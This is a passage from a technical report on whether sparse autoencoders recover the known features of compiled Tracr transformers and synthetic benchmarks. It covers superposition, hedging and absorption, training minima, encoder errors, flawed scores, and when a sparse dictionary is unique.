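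They compiled one program that reverses a sequence and another that sorts it, with the digits 1 to 5 as the vocabulary and at most five tokens. Their compression differs from that of Lindner and colleagues in two relevant ways. First, they apply a ReLU when expanding the compressed activations, which sets small negative errors to zero. Second, their output loss compares the compressed model's outputs with the original model's, and has a weight of only 0.01, against 1 for the outputs of the layers. This comparison should remove the incentive that Smith suspected, because outputs larger than the original's now increase the loss.

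Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs with 100 latents and an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 on the activations after the final layer. The uncompressed reversal model has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, a ratio of features to dimensions of roughly 0.3. As compression removed dimensions, the ratio rose to 1. Below about 12 dimensions, the number of effective features fell in step with the number of dimensions, and eventually the model could no longer do the task. Sorting followed the same pattern, with about 10 effective features. Ordinary transformers of the same shape, trained from scratch on the two tasks, converged to the same numbers of effective features, so Tracr's compiled weights probably don't explain the results.

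Tracr's models do contain a lot of redundancy, as Bereska and colleagues infer from the gap between 12 and 45. But F is not a count of variables, and it would be lower than the compiler's count even for a perfect SAE. The table gives the F that different dictionaries would produce, excluding BOS and assuming inputs are drawn uniformly from the four letters.

| Activations | Dictionary | Latents in use | F |
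|---|---|---|---|
| Token and position only | Compiler's | 9 | 8.9 |
| Token and position only | Pair | 20 | 20.0 |
| Final frac_prevs activations | Compiler's | 12 | 10.0 |
| Final frac_prevs activations without a, b and c | Compiler's | 9 | 7.2 |

In the third row, an SAE that recovered every active feature of frac_prevs would have F = 10, although 12 of its latents are in use and the compiler lists 14 features. The constant `one` causes most of the difference because it accounts for 29% of all activation. The first two rows show a more serious problem, which is that the pair dictionary describes exactly the same activations as the compiler's dictionary but more than doubles F. The type of SAE that Bereska and colleagues used can represent either dictionary.

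An F of 10 for sorting could therefore mean either that the SAE had one latent for each of the five digits and each of the five positions, or that it had ten latents that all mixed digits with positions. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a one-to-one match between latents and real features. They say that splitting a feature among several latents inflates F and merging features lowers it. They didn't compare the latents with the compiler's variables, although Tracr would have allowed it.

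F also depends on the SAE's settings. In their experiment on a different task, as the dictionary grew, F levelled off when λ was at least 0.1 but kept rising when λ was 0.01. They recommend using F mainly to compare networks, but suggest that its absolute value may be meaningful in tasks as constrained as these two.

### Superposition within a single program

Both groups give similar explanations for the lack of superposition. Bereska and colleagues point out that superposition relies on sparsity, whereas reversing or sorting a sequence requires much the same activity each time. Smith notes that a language model might have one mechanism for French grammar and another for Python code, which rarely run on the same text, so their variables can share dimensions with little harm. Overlap does much more harm among the variables within one mechanism because they are in use at the same time, and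 a compiled model has only one mechanism, which always runs.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which Smith cites, distinguishes alternating interference, between features that don't occur together, from simultaneous interference, between features that do. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with a dot product of −0.3, and each has strength 1 when active. If only the second is active, a later layer reads −0.3 for the first, and a ReLU corrects this to zero. If both are active, the layer reads 0.7 for the first instead of 1, and a ReLU leaves this unchanged. A later layer could still round 0.7 up if the feature can only be 0 or 1, but not if it is a numerical variable such as a fraction, where 0.7 might be the true value. The ReLU that Bereska and colleagues added therefore removes some alternating interference but doesn't reduce simultaneous interference.

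The compressed frac_prevs model looks like a counterexample because it runs a single program on every input, yet the directions of its position numbers overlap. Lindner and colleagues describe compressed models as putting less important features in superposition, but this model needs its position numbers to tell which tokens came earlier. A better explanation is that only one position number is active at a time, so interference among them is always alternating. By contrast, tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs are all active at every x, and they mostly have their own dimensions, although the duplicates tokens:x and is_x partially overlap.

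So the explanation holds if applied to features instead of tasks, because two values of a one-hot variable exclude each other as completely as two tasks that never occur together. Smith's statement that models exploit the sparsity of tasks, and not sparsity within a task, is too strong for programs that store most of their variables in one-hot form.

These programs should allow quite a lot of superposition. In n dimensions, 2n directions can fit with no positive dot product between any two, if both ends of each axis are used. Five position numbers therefore fit in three dimensions and four tokens in two. A layer that reads them through a ReLU recovers all nine values exactly, since only one position and one token are active at a time. With the compiler's dictionary, F would be 8.9 in five dimensions, or about 1.8 per dimension.

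Bereska and colleagues never saw a ratio above 1, and a lack of sparsity can't fully explain this. Training may fail to find arrangements with a higher ratio, or the effective features in their models may not be one-hot values. Their selection of models may also have contributed. According to their appendix, they took activations only from compressed models with perfect accuracy, which would exclude a model that gave a few wrong answers because its features overlapped.

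Their measure would probably have missed the overlap in frac_prevs as well. If the compressed model drops a, b and c and keeps everything else at full strength, a perfect SAE would give F = 7.2, as in the last row of the table. At eight dimensions, where Lindner and colleagues saw the position numbers overlap, the ratio of F to dimensions is 0.9, which would count as no superposition. The ratio reaches 1.2 at six dimensions, around the point where the model's error starts to grow.

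The overlap in these models is relatively easy for an SAE to handle, because two position numbers never occur together, whereas features 1 and 3 did in the pentagon. In a language model, even features that rarely occur together sometimes will. A good score on compressed frac_prevs would therefore be little evidence that an SAE can handle the harder cases.

### The closest available recovery score

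No published study appears to go through the variables of a compiled program and report which of them an SAE recovered, although such a result could easily go unnoticed in an appendix or a blog post. This is a little surprising, because nearly all work on SAE designs already includes experiments on synthetic models, according to *SynthSAEBench*, and an uncompressed frac_prevs model would be about as easy to test. Gupta and colleagues considered evaluating SAEs on InterpBench but decided against it.

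The closest experiment to a test of SAEs on a compiled transformer is in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a transformer with a known MLP computation. By construction, each MLP layer outputs a sum of K vectors, one for each active neuron. The experiment compares an SAE trained on the layer's output with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the output from the layer's input. Each is scored by the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between the neurons' vectors and its learned dictionary.

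The transcoder's average cosine was 52.6% higher than the SAE's. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the SAE's average must have been below about 0.66, so it can't have recovered all the vectors well. The transcoder's final error was also 3.8 times lower, even though the SAE's input is the same vector it is supposed to reproduce. A likely reason is that the transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates, while the SAE receives only the sum and has to separate it into the vectors that were added.

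The same comparison would be easy to run on the MLP layers of a compiled model, but it would need a different standard of success. The known vectors in *Sparse Transformer* belong to neurons, and a program variable doesn't always correspond to a single neuron. If several neurons in a compiled lookup table write to is_x, their vectors lie along the same direction, and a dictionary with a separate latent for each neuron would have no single latent for is_x.

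## What a failure to recover known features reveals

If an SAE trained on a compiled model appears to have no latent for is_x, the SAE may have failed, but it is also possible that is_x is missing from the activations, that the objective rewards a different dictionary, or that the score failed to detect a good match. The table lists five possible causes with a check for each. The order matters because a later check can give a misleading result if an earlier cause is present.

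| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The feature is no longer in the activations | Try to predict its value from the activations, using the correct labels |
| The objective prefers another dictionary | Compare the loss of the trained SAE with the loss of one built from the true directions |
| The objective prefers the true dictionary, but training misses it | Start training at the true dictionary and see whether it stays there |
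| The encoder cannot compute the right activations | Fix the dictionary and solve for the best activations on each input |
| The score is wrong | Score the true dictionary itself, then a random one |

Comparing losses separates the middle three causes:

1. Measure the loss of the trained SAE.
2. Build a second SAE whose decoder holds the true directions, train only its encoder and offset, and measure its loss.
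3. Discard both encoders and solve for the activations that minimise the loss on each input, once with each dictionary.

If the SAE built from the true directions has the lower loss in step 2, training missed a better solution. If the trained SAE's dictionary has the lower loss in both steps, the true directions don't minimize the objective. If the true dictionary does better only in step 3, the encoder is preventing the SAE from recovering the true features.

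In the token and position example, the failure can be traced to the objective without training an SAE, because the pair dictionary has a lower loss than the compiler's, according to this report's original calculation earlier. A second check is to start training at the true dictionary. If the SAE moves away from it while the loss falls, the objective is again responsible. If the SAE stays, the true dictionary is at least a local minimum, though another dictionary could still have a lower loss.

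### Features that are missing or rare

Compression can drop a known feature or change its encoding, as it seems to have done with target_pos in sort_unique. A simple supervised test for this is to fit a linear threshold for each value of target_pos. If the count survives only as a strength along one direction, the thresholds can pick out the lowest and highest counts but none in between. With a one-hot encoding, they could pick out every value. Success only at the extremes would therefore suggest that the six features on the compiler's list have become one.

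A feature can also be so rare that learning it barely lowers an SAE's training loss. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and added up about 20 of them to make each input. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. In one version of the experiment, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, compared with the 7 to 9% mentioned earlier for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

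The recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. If they were exactly the most frequent, the 7 to 9% of features recovered would account for 50 to 59% of all feature occurrences, and the 43% recovered by TopK would account for about 99%. Counting every feature equally makes TopK's result in particular look worse than it is, although anyone searching for a rare feature would still not find it. Rarity is a weak explanation for the failures on frac_prevs, because with five-token inputs drawn evenly from the four letters, every feature that occurs at all is active in at least one position in six.

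### One dataset, two outcomes

In the other version of the experiment, every feature was equally common, which makes the failure harder to explain away. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance (67 to 73% across both versions) but recovered almost none of the features. The features were recoverable, since TopK recovered 99.9% of them from the same data.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit of 20 latents on every input, which allows fewer alternative representations. If so, the objective would be responsible for the other failures. But poor training could produce the same result. One could test this by converting a trained TopK SAE into a BatchTopK SAE, which requires changing only the rule that selects latents. If the converted SAE has a lower error than a BatchTopK SAE trained from scratch, the true dictionary was the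 better solution and training missed it. Korznikov and colleagues don't report this comparison.

There is some reason to suspect that the failures come from how the SAEs were trained. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on data from *SynthSAEBench*. With 20 latents active, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. In the benchmark's own tests, which did not include TopK, Matryoshka SAEs did best at recovering both feature directions and feature activity. The two studies used different scores and settings, so their results don't clearly contradict each other. One difference may be that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the benchmark, added a special loss when training Matryoshka SAEs to revive inactive latents, and found that it improved the results.

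### Hedging and absorption

When an SAE has too few latents, mixing features can lower its error even without a sparsity penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular, each has strength 1 when active, and B appears in half of the inputs that contain A and in no others. If an SAE with one latent learns A exactly, its average squared error on these inputs is 0.5. A latent whose cosine similarity is 0.85 with A and 0.53 with B lowers the error to 0.19.

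A second latent solves this problem, since the SAE can now represent A and B separately with no error. But with two latents, an L1 penalty favours the absorption described earlier for letters and vowels. One latent represents A without B, and the other represents A and B together. Widening the dictionary can therefore replace hedging with absorption. The two problems look different in the scores:

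| Problem | Cosine of the closest latent with A | Share of A's occurrences on which that latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.85 | 100% |
| Absorption | 1 | 50% |

A cosine threshold of 0.9 would catch the hedging but miss the absorption, while checking only how often the latent detects A would do the opposite. Matryoshka SAEs use nested dictionaries to counter absorption, but the smaller dictionaries are narrow, so they should be more prone to hedging.

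*SynthSAEBench* includes the conditions for both problems. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child at a time. The benchmark also adds random correlations between features. Its recommended SAEs are narrow because researchers assume that SAEs for language models have fewer latents than the model has features.

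When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, nearly all the SAEs explained more variance, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. This fits with hedging. Matryoshka SAEs did not explain more variance, apparently because more of their latents stopped activating. Changing the number of independent patterns in the correlations made almost no difference. The ranking of the designs also stayed the same when the trees had up to six levels instead of three. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hierarchy and superposition matter more than the added correlations, but their experiments vary the depth of the hierarchy without removing it.

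They conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE design and training, since the features really are linear directions. That seems right, but design problems and training problems call for different remedies. If a narrow SAE can lower its error by mixing features, better training will only make it mix them more effectively. Testing SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same data would show how much of the failure comes from having too few latents. This is easy to do on a compiled model, which has few known features.

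### Flat regions and dead latents

Even when the true dictionary has the lowest loss, training may stop at a different one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with two perpendicular features and two latents, with at most one latent active at a time. The first latent activates for both features and reconstructs each as the vector (1/2, 1/2). The second latent is dead, meaning it never activates. The squared error is 1/2 for each feature, compared with zero for the correct dictionary.

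No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces this error, which is why the paper calls this solution a spurious partial minimum. The best encoder gives a total error of 1 whichever direction the first latent points in. The latent can therefore rotate until it represents only the first feature, but the error won't fall until the dead latent starts to represent the second. The paper points out that this helps explain why researchers get better results by restarting dead latents.

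The paper also proves that hierarchical features can produce absorption at partial minima. An SAE could therefore show absorption because training got stuck at such a minimum, not only because a sparsity penalty favors it. The loss comparison would distinguish these cases.

The theorems assume very sparse data. They approximate the loss using inputs with a single active feature, and the error bound applies when inputs have at most about one active feature on average. The final activations of frac_prevs average 3.8 active features, so the theorems don't cover them directly. Dead latents can still occur there, and the model is small enough that one can count them and retrain the autoencoder from many random starts.

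*SynthSAEBench* has examples of poor training at a larger scale. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had many latents that hardly ever activated, despite an extra loss meant to prevent this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret these latents as a sign of poor local minima.

### Good directions with a poor encoder

An SAE's simple encoder may choose the wrong latents even if the dictionary is right. In another of Google DeepMind's 2024 research notes, Smith proposed a way to separate encoder errors from dictionary errors. Inference-time optimisation keeps the trained dictionary, discards the encoder and searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions for each input. Finding the exact optimum is intractable in general, so Smith used a greedy method. At each step it picks the direction that best matches the part of the vector still unexplained, then adjusts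 the strengths of all the directions chosen so far.

On SAEs for a one-layer language model, replacing the original encoders with a search preserved more of the model's performance at the same L0. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an average of 99 active latents, and it remained the best even when the search could use far fewer. A random dictionary performed very poorly. The search and the encoders mostly agreed about strong activations of a latent, but their estimates of weak ones were barely correlated.

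On a compiled model, one can run the same search with the true dictionary. If the search finds the program's variables but the SAE's encoder doesn't, the encoder caused the failure. If the search also gets them wrong, the vector may be ambiguous, as it was for features 1 and 3 in the pentagon.

Using a better search during training can make matters worse. Matching pursuit SAEs replace the encoder with a greedy search. In *SynthSAEBench*, they explained the most variance of any design tested but scored poorly on both recovering feature directions and detecting features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition by using fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance but matched the true features less well, while the other designs explained less variance. The search seems to have used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data. Smith had raised a related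 concern, that a powerful search might find features the network doesn't use, and so used only dictionaries learned by ordinary SAEs.

In another *SynthSAEBench* experiment, as the strengths of the features became more variable, every SAE design learned better directions but got worse at detecting when features were active. Variation makes a feature's direction easier to find, but weak occurrences are hard to tell from interference. One-hot variables in compiled models always have the same strength, so they lack the variation that helps SAEs find directions.

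TopK's near-perfect recovery in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues may hide a similar problem, because their score measures only directions. With 20 active features of equal strength in 100 dimensions, the read-out of an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The read-out of an active feature averages about 1, with almost the same spread. Many of the 3,180 inactive features therefore exceed 1 by chance. If the encoder reads along the true directions and keeps the 20 largest values, only about seven of them will belong to active features. TopK can evidently learn the right directions from such data, but it could still misidentify most of the active features in any single input.

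### Scores with little room to fail

A metric should give the true dictionary a perfect score and a random one a low score. Nobody can test the first requirement on a language model, but Korznikov and colleagues tested a version of the second. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. One had a fixed random decoder, one had a fixed random encoder, and the third, described earlier, had decoder directions that had to stay near their random starting points. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, using the starting distribution they preferred for each restriction. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a labelled concept, and editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact without disturbing others.

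| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline claim that the baselines match trained SAEs relies on picking the best baseline for each score, since no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

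Korznikov and colleagues also calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent of the partly restricted SAE could point exactly at a given feature. But the SAE's directions can move, and a latent can detect a feature fairly well without matching it exactly.

A failed baseline gives a better reason to distrust the scores. On Llama, one JumpReLU SAE with a fixed decoder explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. If a useless SAE scores 0.485, the editing score on that layer can barely distinguish good SAEs from bad ones.

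Scores can also be misleading when the features are known. The F1 gap between supervised detectors and SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* may come partly from the scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the threshold for each detector that gave the best F1 on separate data, but counted an SAE latent as active whenever it was above zero. Very weak activations therefore count as false alarms only for the SAEs. Tuning a threshold for each latent might close part of the gap, and this would also be easy to try on a compiled model.

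### A trained model with a known dictionary

*Sparse Transformer*, by three of the *Sanity Checks* researchers, provides the best case for these checks because its known directions come from real training. The model is a five-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay on at each position. A neuron's input weights, or key, determine when it is active, and its output weights, or value, are the vector it adds to the residual stream. The layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known 256-dimensional vectors, each scaled by a positive strength.

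The neurons also appear to be interpretable. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 of them, then used the descriptions to predict when each neuron would be active. Its predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that modelled the stories equally well. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

The researchers trained SAEs and transcoders on layer 2, each with 8,192 latents. The table gives the reconstruction error as a share of the total and the average best cosine similarity with the true value vectors, over three random seeds.

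| Design | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder cosine | SAE cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder does better in every row. The researchers find this surprising, because the transcoder must learn both the keys and the values, while the SAE is given its target directly. They think an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but unrelated to the mechanism. A transcoder must reproduce what the layer does across many inputs, which rules out such solutions.

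The last section suggested that the transcoder benefits from having the same form as the layer. The researchers reject this as the whole explanation because the advantage remains when the transcoder uses a different k or selection rule. Their experiments show that the match doesn't have to be exact. But every version of the transcoder still applies a linear map to the layer's input and keeps a few large values, which is very close to how the layer chooses its neurons.

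Missing features can't account for the SAE's result, since only 3.5% of the model's neurons are dead. The SAE scored above the average best cosine of about 0.23 that random directions would give, so it learned something, but far less than the full dictionary. Changing k from 8 to 16 barely affected its cosine, so a wrong L0 is an unlikely explanation.

The failure could still come from the objective, the training or the encoder. The researchers stress that the true dictionary is among those the SAE could learn. This is true of the decoder, but the encoder must also identify the eight active neurons from the sum of their outputs. If the value vectors pointed in random directions and all eight neurons were equally active, this would usually work, because the largest read-out from an inactive neuron would be about 0.68, compared with about 1 for the active ones. But if one of the eight were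 active at half the usual strength, the encoder would usually pick an inactive neuron instead. The transcoder doesn't have this problem, because with the correct keys it can identify the active neurons from the layer's input.

The paper doesn't report the loss of an SAE with the true value vectors as its decoder, or a training run that starts from them. Either would take little effort, since the model and its weights are public. If the true decoder gave an error below 0.036, training would be the cause of the failure. If not, solving for the activations would show whether the encoder was the cause. Until these tests are run, the experiment is good evidence that these SAEs don't recover the neurons, but weaker evidence for the explanation the researchers favour.

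### From compiled models to language models

*SynthSAEBench* argues that if SAEs fail on artificial data built as sparse sums of linear directions, they are unlikely to succeed on a language model, whose activations may not have that form. This argument holds only if the test data satisfy everything the method assumes, including enough sparsity.

Even *Sanity Checks* may not meet that condition. Its artificial data are harder than a language model's in one respect, because 20 features are active in only 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic dataset would only be harder, because the features in their artificial data are independent. But their SAEs on Gemma had about 160 active latents, out of 73,728, in 2,304 dimensions. If those numbers reflected the model's real features, and the directions were random and equally strong, reading along the true directions would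 pick the right latents about seven times in ten, compared with one in three on the artificial data. Failure on the artificial data therefore doesn't necessarily mean failure on Gemma.

Compiled models are much further from what SAEs assume:

| Test | Known features | Dimensions | Average number active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed frac_prevs, final layer | 14 | 14 | 3.8 | 27% |
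| *Sanity Checks* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.6% |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.2% |
| *Sparse Transformer*, layer 2 | 8,192 | 256 | 8 | 0.1% |

The table supports Smith's objection that a compiled model lacks the sparsity that leads to superposition because it performs one task all the time. Someone who accepts this can reasonably dismiss a low recovery rate on frac_prevs as due to using SAEs on data they weren't designed for. One-hot variables provide some sparsity within a task, but not enough to make frac_prevs resemble the other three cases.

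The objection is stronger against the recovery rate than against the diagnosis. Suppose an SAE merges tokens:x and is_x because they are always active together and the sparsity penalty is lower for one latent than for two. The same reasoning applies to any two variables that always coincide in a language model's data, however many other features the model has. We can therefore use a cause isolated on frac_prevs to predict where an SAE for Gemma will go wrong, even though we learn very little about Gemma from the percentage of features recovered on frac_prevs.

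Success on a compiled model is weak evidence. TopK's recovery fell from near-perfect to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often features appeared. On Gemma, restricted TopK SAEs scored about as well as trained ones. They take this as a sign that TopK's advantage came from the artificial setup. That inference is indirect, because the Gemma scores don't measure recovery, but nobody has shown that the advantage carries over to real models. An SAE that recovers all of frac_prevs has handled a few variables in a space with little superposition, and may have had enough latents to memorise every activation.

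A failure on *Sparse Transformer* is stronger evidence against SAEs than a failure on frac_prevs, because the model's outputs have the sparse form that SAEs assume and its features come from training on text. But the model is small and trained on children's stories, and its known features are the neurons of a single layer. Descriptions of those neurons are 87% accurate, which makes the neurons a sensible choice of features, though other choices may also be sensible.

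## Whether known features are a fair standard when several dictionaries fit equally well

Someone who defends SAEs could accept every failure described so far and still reject the standard that makes them count as failures. The argument would run:

1. An SAE learns only from activations.
2. Several dictionaries reproduce a compiled model's activations equally well and equally sparsely.
3. So an SAE that learns one of the others has done nothing wrong by missing the compiler's.

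Ordinary SAEs learn only from activations because researchers chose to train them that way. Anyone who can train an SAE on a model's activations can usually read the model's weights too, and transcoders already learn from a layer's input as well as its output.

Whether several dictionaries fit equally well depends on the data. For tokens and positions, the pair dictionary does better than the compiler's, since it has a lower L0 and L1. On other data, only one sparse dictionary fits, and a theorem gives conditions under which this happens.

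An SAE can be excused for not recovering the compiler's features when several dictionaries fit equally well. But researchers usually train SAEs to make claims about the model, such as that a certain latent is the variable it uses to compute its answer. Such a claim can be false even if the SAE minimised its loss perfectly. So the compiler's features might be a fair standard for these claims even if they are an unfair one for the SAE. Calculations with no named source are original to this report.

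### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data of the form y = Aa, where the columns of A are m feature directions and at most k entries of a are non-zero. They ask when a different dictionary with m directions could reproduce the same data exactly, also using at most k directions per sample.

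The spark condition requires that two different combinations of at most k features in the dictionary never give the same vector. The pentagon fails it for k = 2, because features 1 and 3 can combine to give the same vector as feature 2.

The condition on the samples is that every possible set of k features occurs, with enough variety in the strengths. With strengths drawn at random between 0 and 1, k + 1 samples of each set are enough. When both conditions hold, the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its directions. Any method that reconstructs the data exactly within the sparsity limit must then have found the true features, so the second premise in the defence of the SAE is false.

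The case k = 2 shows why varied strengths matter. Samples that combine features 1 and 2 in different proportions spread out over a plane. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, so with enough samples, some pair must reproduce two samples that don't lie on the same line through the origin. That pair then spans the same plane. The same argument applies to features 1 and 3. The two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1, and intersections like this identify the individual directions. Most of the proof shows that the rival dictionary must contain these directions.

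The number of samples that the theorem shows to be sufficient grows very quickly. It is 36 × 3 = 108 for nine features with two active, and more than 10²⁰⁰ for 16,384 features with 80 active. Fewer samples may be enough, so the theorem doesn't show that a language model's features are unrecoverable, but it can't be used to show that they are recoverable either.

In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extended the result to noisy data, to dictionaries that are somewhat too wide, and to data in which only some combinations occur. For each feature, no other feature may appear in all the combinations that contain it. Their result still requires many samples of each combination at varied strengths, more than 36 in the example with nine features. It also requires every feature to appear in the same number of combinations, a condition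 that four tokens and five positions can't satisfy.

Compiled activations violate the conditions in ways that matter more than this last one:

| Condition | In frac_prevs | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Features that occur together vary in relative strength | A token and its position are always both at strength 1 | Part of one direction can move into the other |
| No feature always comes with the same other feature | `one` accompanies every feature, and tokens:x accompanies is_x | Features that always occur together can merge |
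| Two allowed combinations never give the same vector | True before compression, not guaranteed after it | A false explanation can fit exactly, as in the pentagon |

Compression to eight dimensions breaks the original spark condition. Five features are active at every x, so the condition would require any ten of the 11 remaining directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in eight dimensions. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition requires independence only among the features active in either of two combinations that actually occur. Once the model has dropped a, b and c, two such combinations contain at most six features between them, so this weaker condition could still hold.

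### What compiled activations leave undetermined

For tokens and positions, the freedom has a simple form. Take any vector v, add it to every token direction and subtract it from every position direction. Each activation contains one token and one position, both at strength 1, so

(e_token + v) + (e_position − v) = e_token + e_position

and nothing changes. The new dictionary still has nine latents, two of which are active on each input. Its encoder reads the same entries of x as before and rescales them to allow for the new lengths. In the 14-dimensional model v has 14 coordinates, and one can choose all of them freely.

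A TopK SAE with k = 2 has zero error for every v. If v is perpendicular to all nine directions, each latent's cosine with the feature it represents is 0.71 when v has length 1 and 0.32 when v has length 3. With a threshold of 0.9, no feature would count as recovered in either case, although each latent is active on exactly the right inputs.

The L1 penalty depends on v, but it isn't lowest at the compiler's choice. Setting v to half the difference between the average position direction and the average token direction lowers mean L1 from 2 to 1.88. So the penalty pushes even an SAE with only nine latents and no decoder offset away from the compiler's dictionary. The move is small here, and the cosines stay at 0.94.

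The freedom to shift the directions disappears once the strengths vary independently. With a token at strength s and a position at strength r, the shifted directions leave an error of (s − r)v. Each of the 20 combinations of a token and a position covers part of a plane, and an exact dictionary with two active latents needs two directions in every plane. That makes 40 places to fill, counting a direction once for each plane it lies in. A token direction lies in five of these planes, a position direction in four, and any other direction in at most one. Nine latents can fill 40 places only if they are the compiler's nine. With ten or 11 latents, the compiler's nine must still be among them. With 12, one position direction can be replaced by four directions, each combining that position with a different token.

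The one-hot encoding causes this ambiguity, which doesn't affect the numerical variable frac_prevs in the same way. At an x in the last position, the fraction can take five values while everything else stays the same, so those five activations lie on a line in the frac_prevs direction.

The activations determine the differences between a one-hot variable's values, leaving only the vector v that all the values share free. Replacing c with a at the same position changes the activation by e_a − e_c, whatever v is.

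### What the weights settle

The best reply to the objection that several dictionaries can fit the activations equally well is that the compiler builds its features into the weights rather than deriving them from activations. Particular weights write each feature and others read it. Two such dictionaries can imply different things about those weights, and perhaps at most one is right.

The duplicates tokens:x and is_x are the clearest case. In the later layers of frac_prevs, one merged latent fits every normal input, although the attention head reads only is_x. Suppose someone intervenes at the c in "x a c x", just before this head runs:

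- Setting is_x to 1 there should change the fractions from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. Turning on the merged latent gives this result, because the head ignores the tokens:x part.
- Setting tokens:x to 1 there should change nothing. The merged latent can't make this change at all, because it always moves is_x too.

Whether the merged latent is a mistake depends on how someone interprets it. It gives correct predictions as a description of is_x. But anyone who looked at the inputs that activate it would probably label it "the token is x" and wrongly conclude that the head reads the token's identity. They could correct this label by examining the weights, but not from the activations after the first MLP layer.

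This reply is weaker than it looks for the shift by v. Suppose v has a component of 0.5 along tokens:x. In the shifted dictionary, every token latent raises the first MLP layer's reading of tokens:x by 0.5 and every position latent lowers it by 0.5. These effects always cancel because every input has both a token and a position. The compiler's dictionary describes the layer more simply, since positions have no effect on that reading. But replacing one token with another gives the same result for every v, so a shifted dictionary makes no false prediction about such replacements. It makes false predictions only if someone adds or removes a latent on its own.

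The writing weights don't determine v either. If a transformer has separate embedding vectors for tokens and positions, adding v to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves the network's activations and answers unchanged. To that extent, the compiler's directions are a convention. Along directions that no later layer reads, such as those for a, b and c, even the reading weights provide no basis for choosing v.

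A stronger version of the objection is that the program itself isn't unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can match several circuits in a network, and one circuit can match several algorithms. For instance, one can describe the head in frac_prevs as averaging marks, or as counting them and dividing by the number of tokens. This is a good reason not to treat the program's text as the only correct explanation, but it matters less for testing SAEs, because both descriptions need is_x at the same place in the network.

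### Two programs with the same behaviour

The reply depends on whether interventions can single out the compiler's features. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) tested this on two Tracr programs.

The paper starts from the point that two systems can make identical predictions and still respond differently to changes. One system might add modulo 5 using a lookup table that stores a separate answer for each of the 25 pairs of numbers, while another applies one shared rule. Changing a stored answer need not affect the others, but changing the rule affects every answer. By Lžičař's count, the lookup table allows 100 independent small changes to the predictions and the shared rule allows four. The pair dictionary resembles the lookup table because one can change "c at position 2" without affecting c anywhere else. No single change to the compiler's latents would do this.

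Both Tracr programs detect an a followed by a b. One uses a joint rule, and the other first computes separately whether the previous token is a and whether the current token is b. They give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four a's and b's.

At four intermediate components, Lžičař removed the two compiler directions that carry the component's result, which altered the model's answer at 17 of the 98 positions. Lžičař then tested which pairs of perpendicular directions could account for the change in the model's outputs. For each pair, Lžičař calculated the effect of slightly strengthening or weakening the component's output along each direction, fitted the two amounts on three quarters of the sequences, and predicted the change on the rest. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

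| Component | Compiler's pair | Best wrong pair of compiler directions | Best of 500 random pairs | Median random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rule: previous token | 0 | 0.691 | 0.057 | 0.601 |
| Separate checks: previous token | 0 | 0.691 | 0.030 | 0.606 |
| Separate checks: current token is b | 0 | 0.674 | 0.058 | 0.674 |
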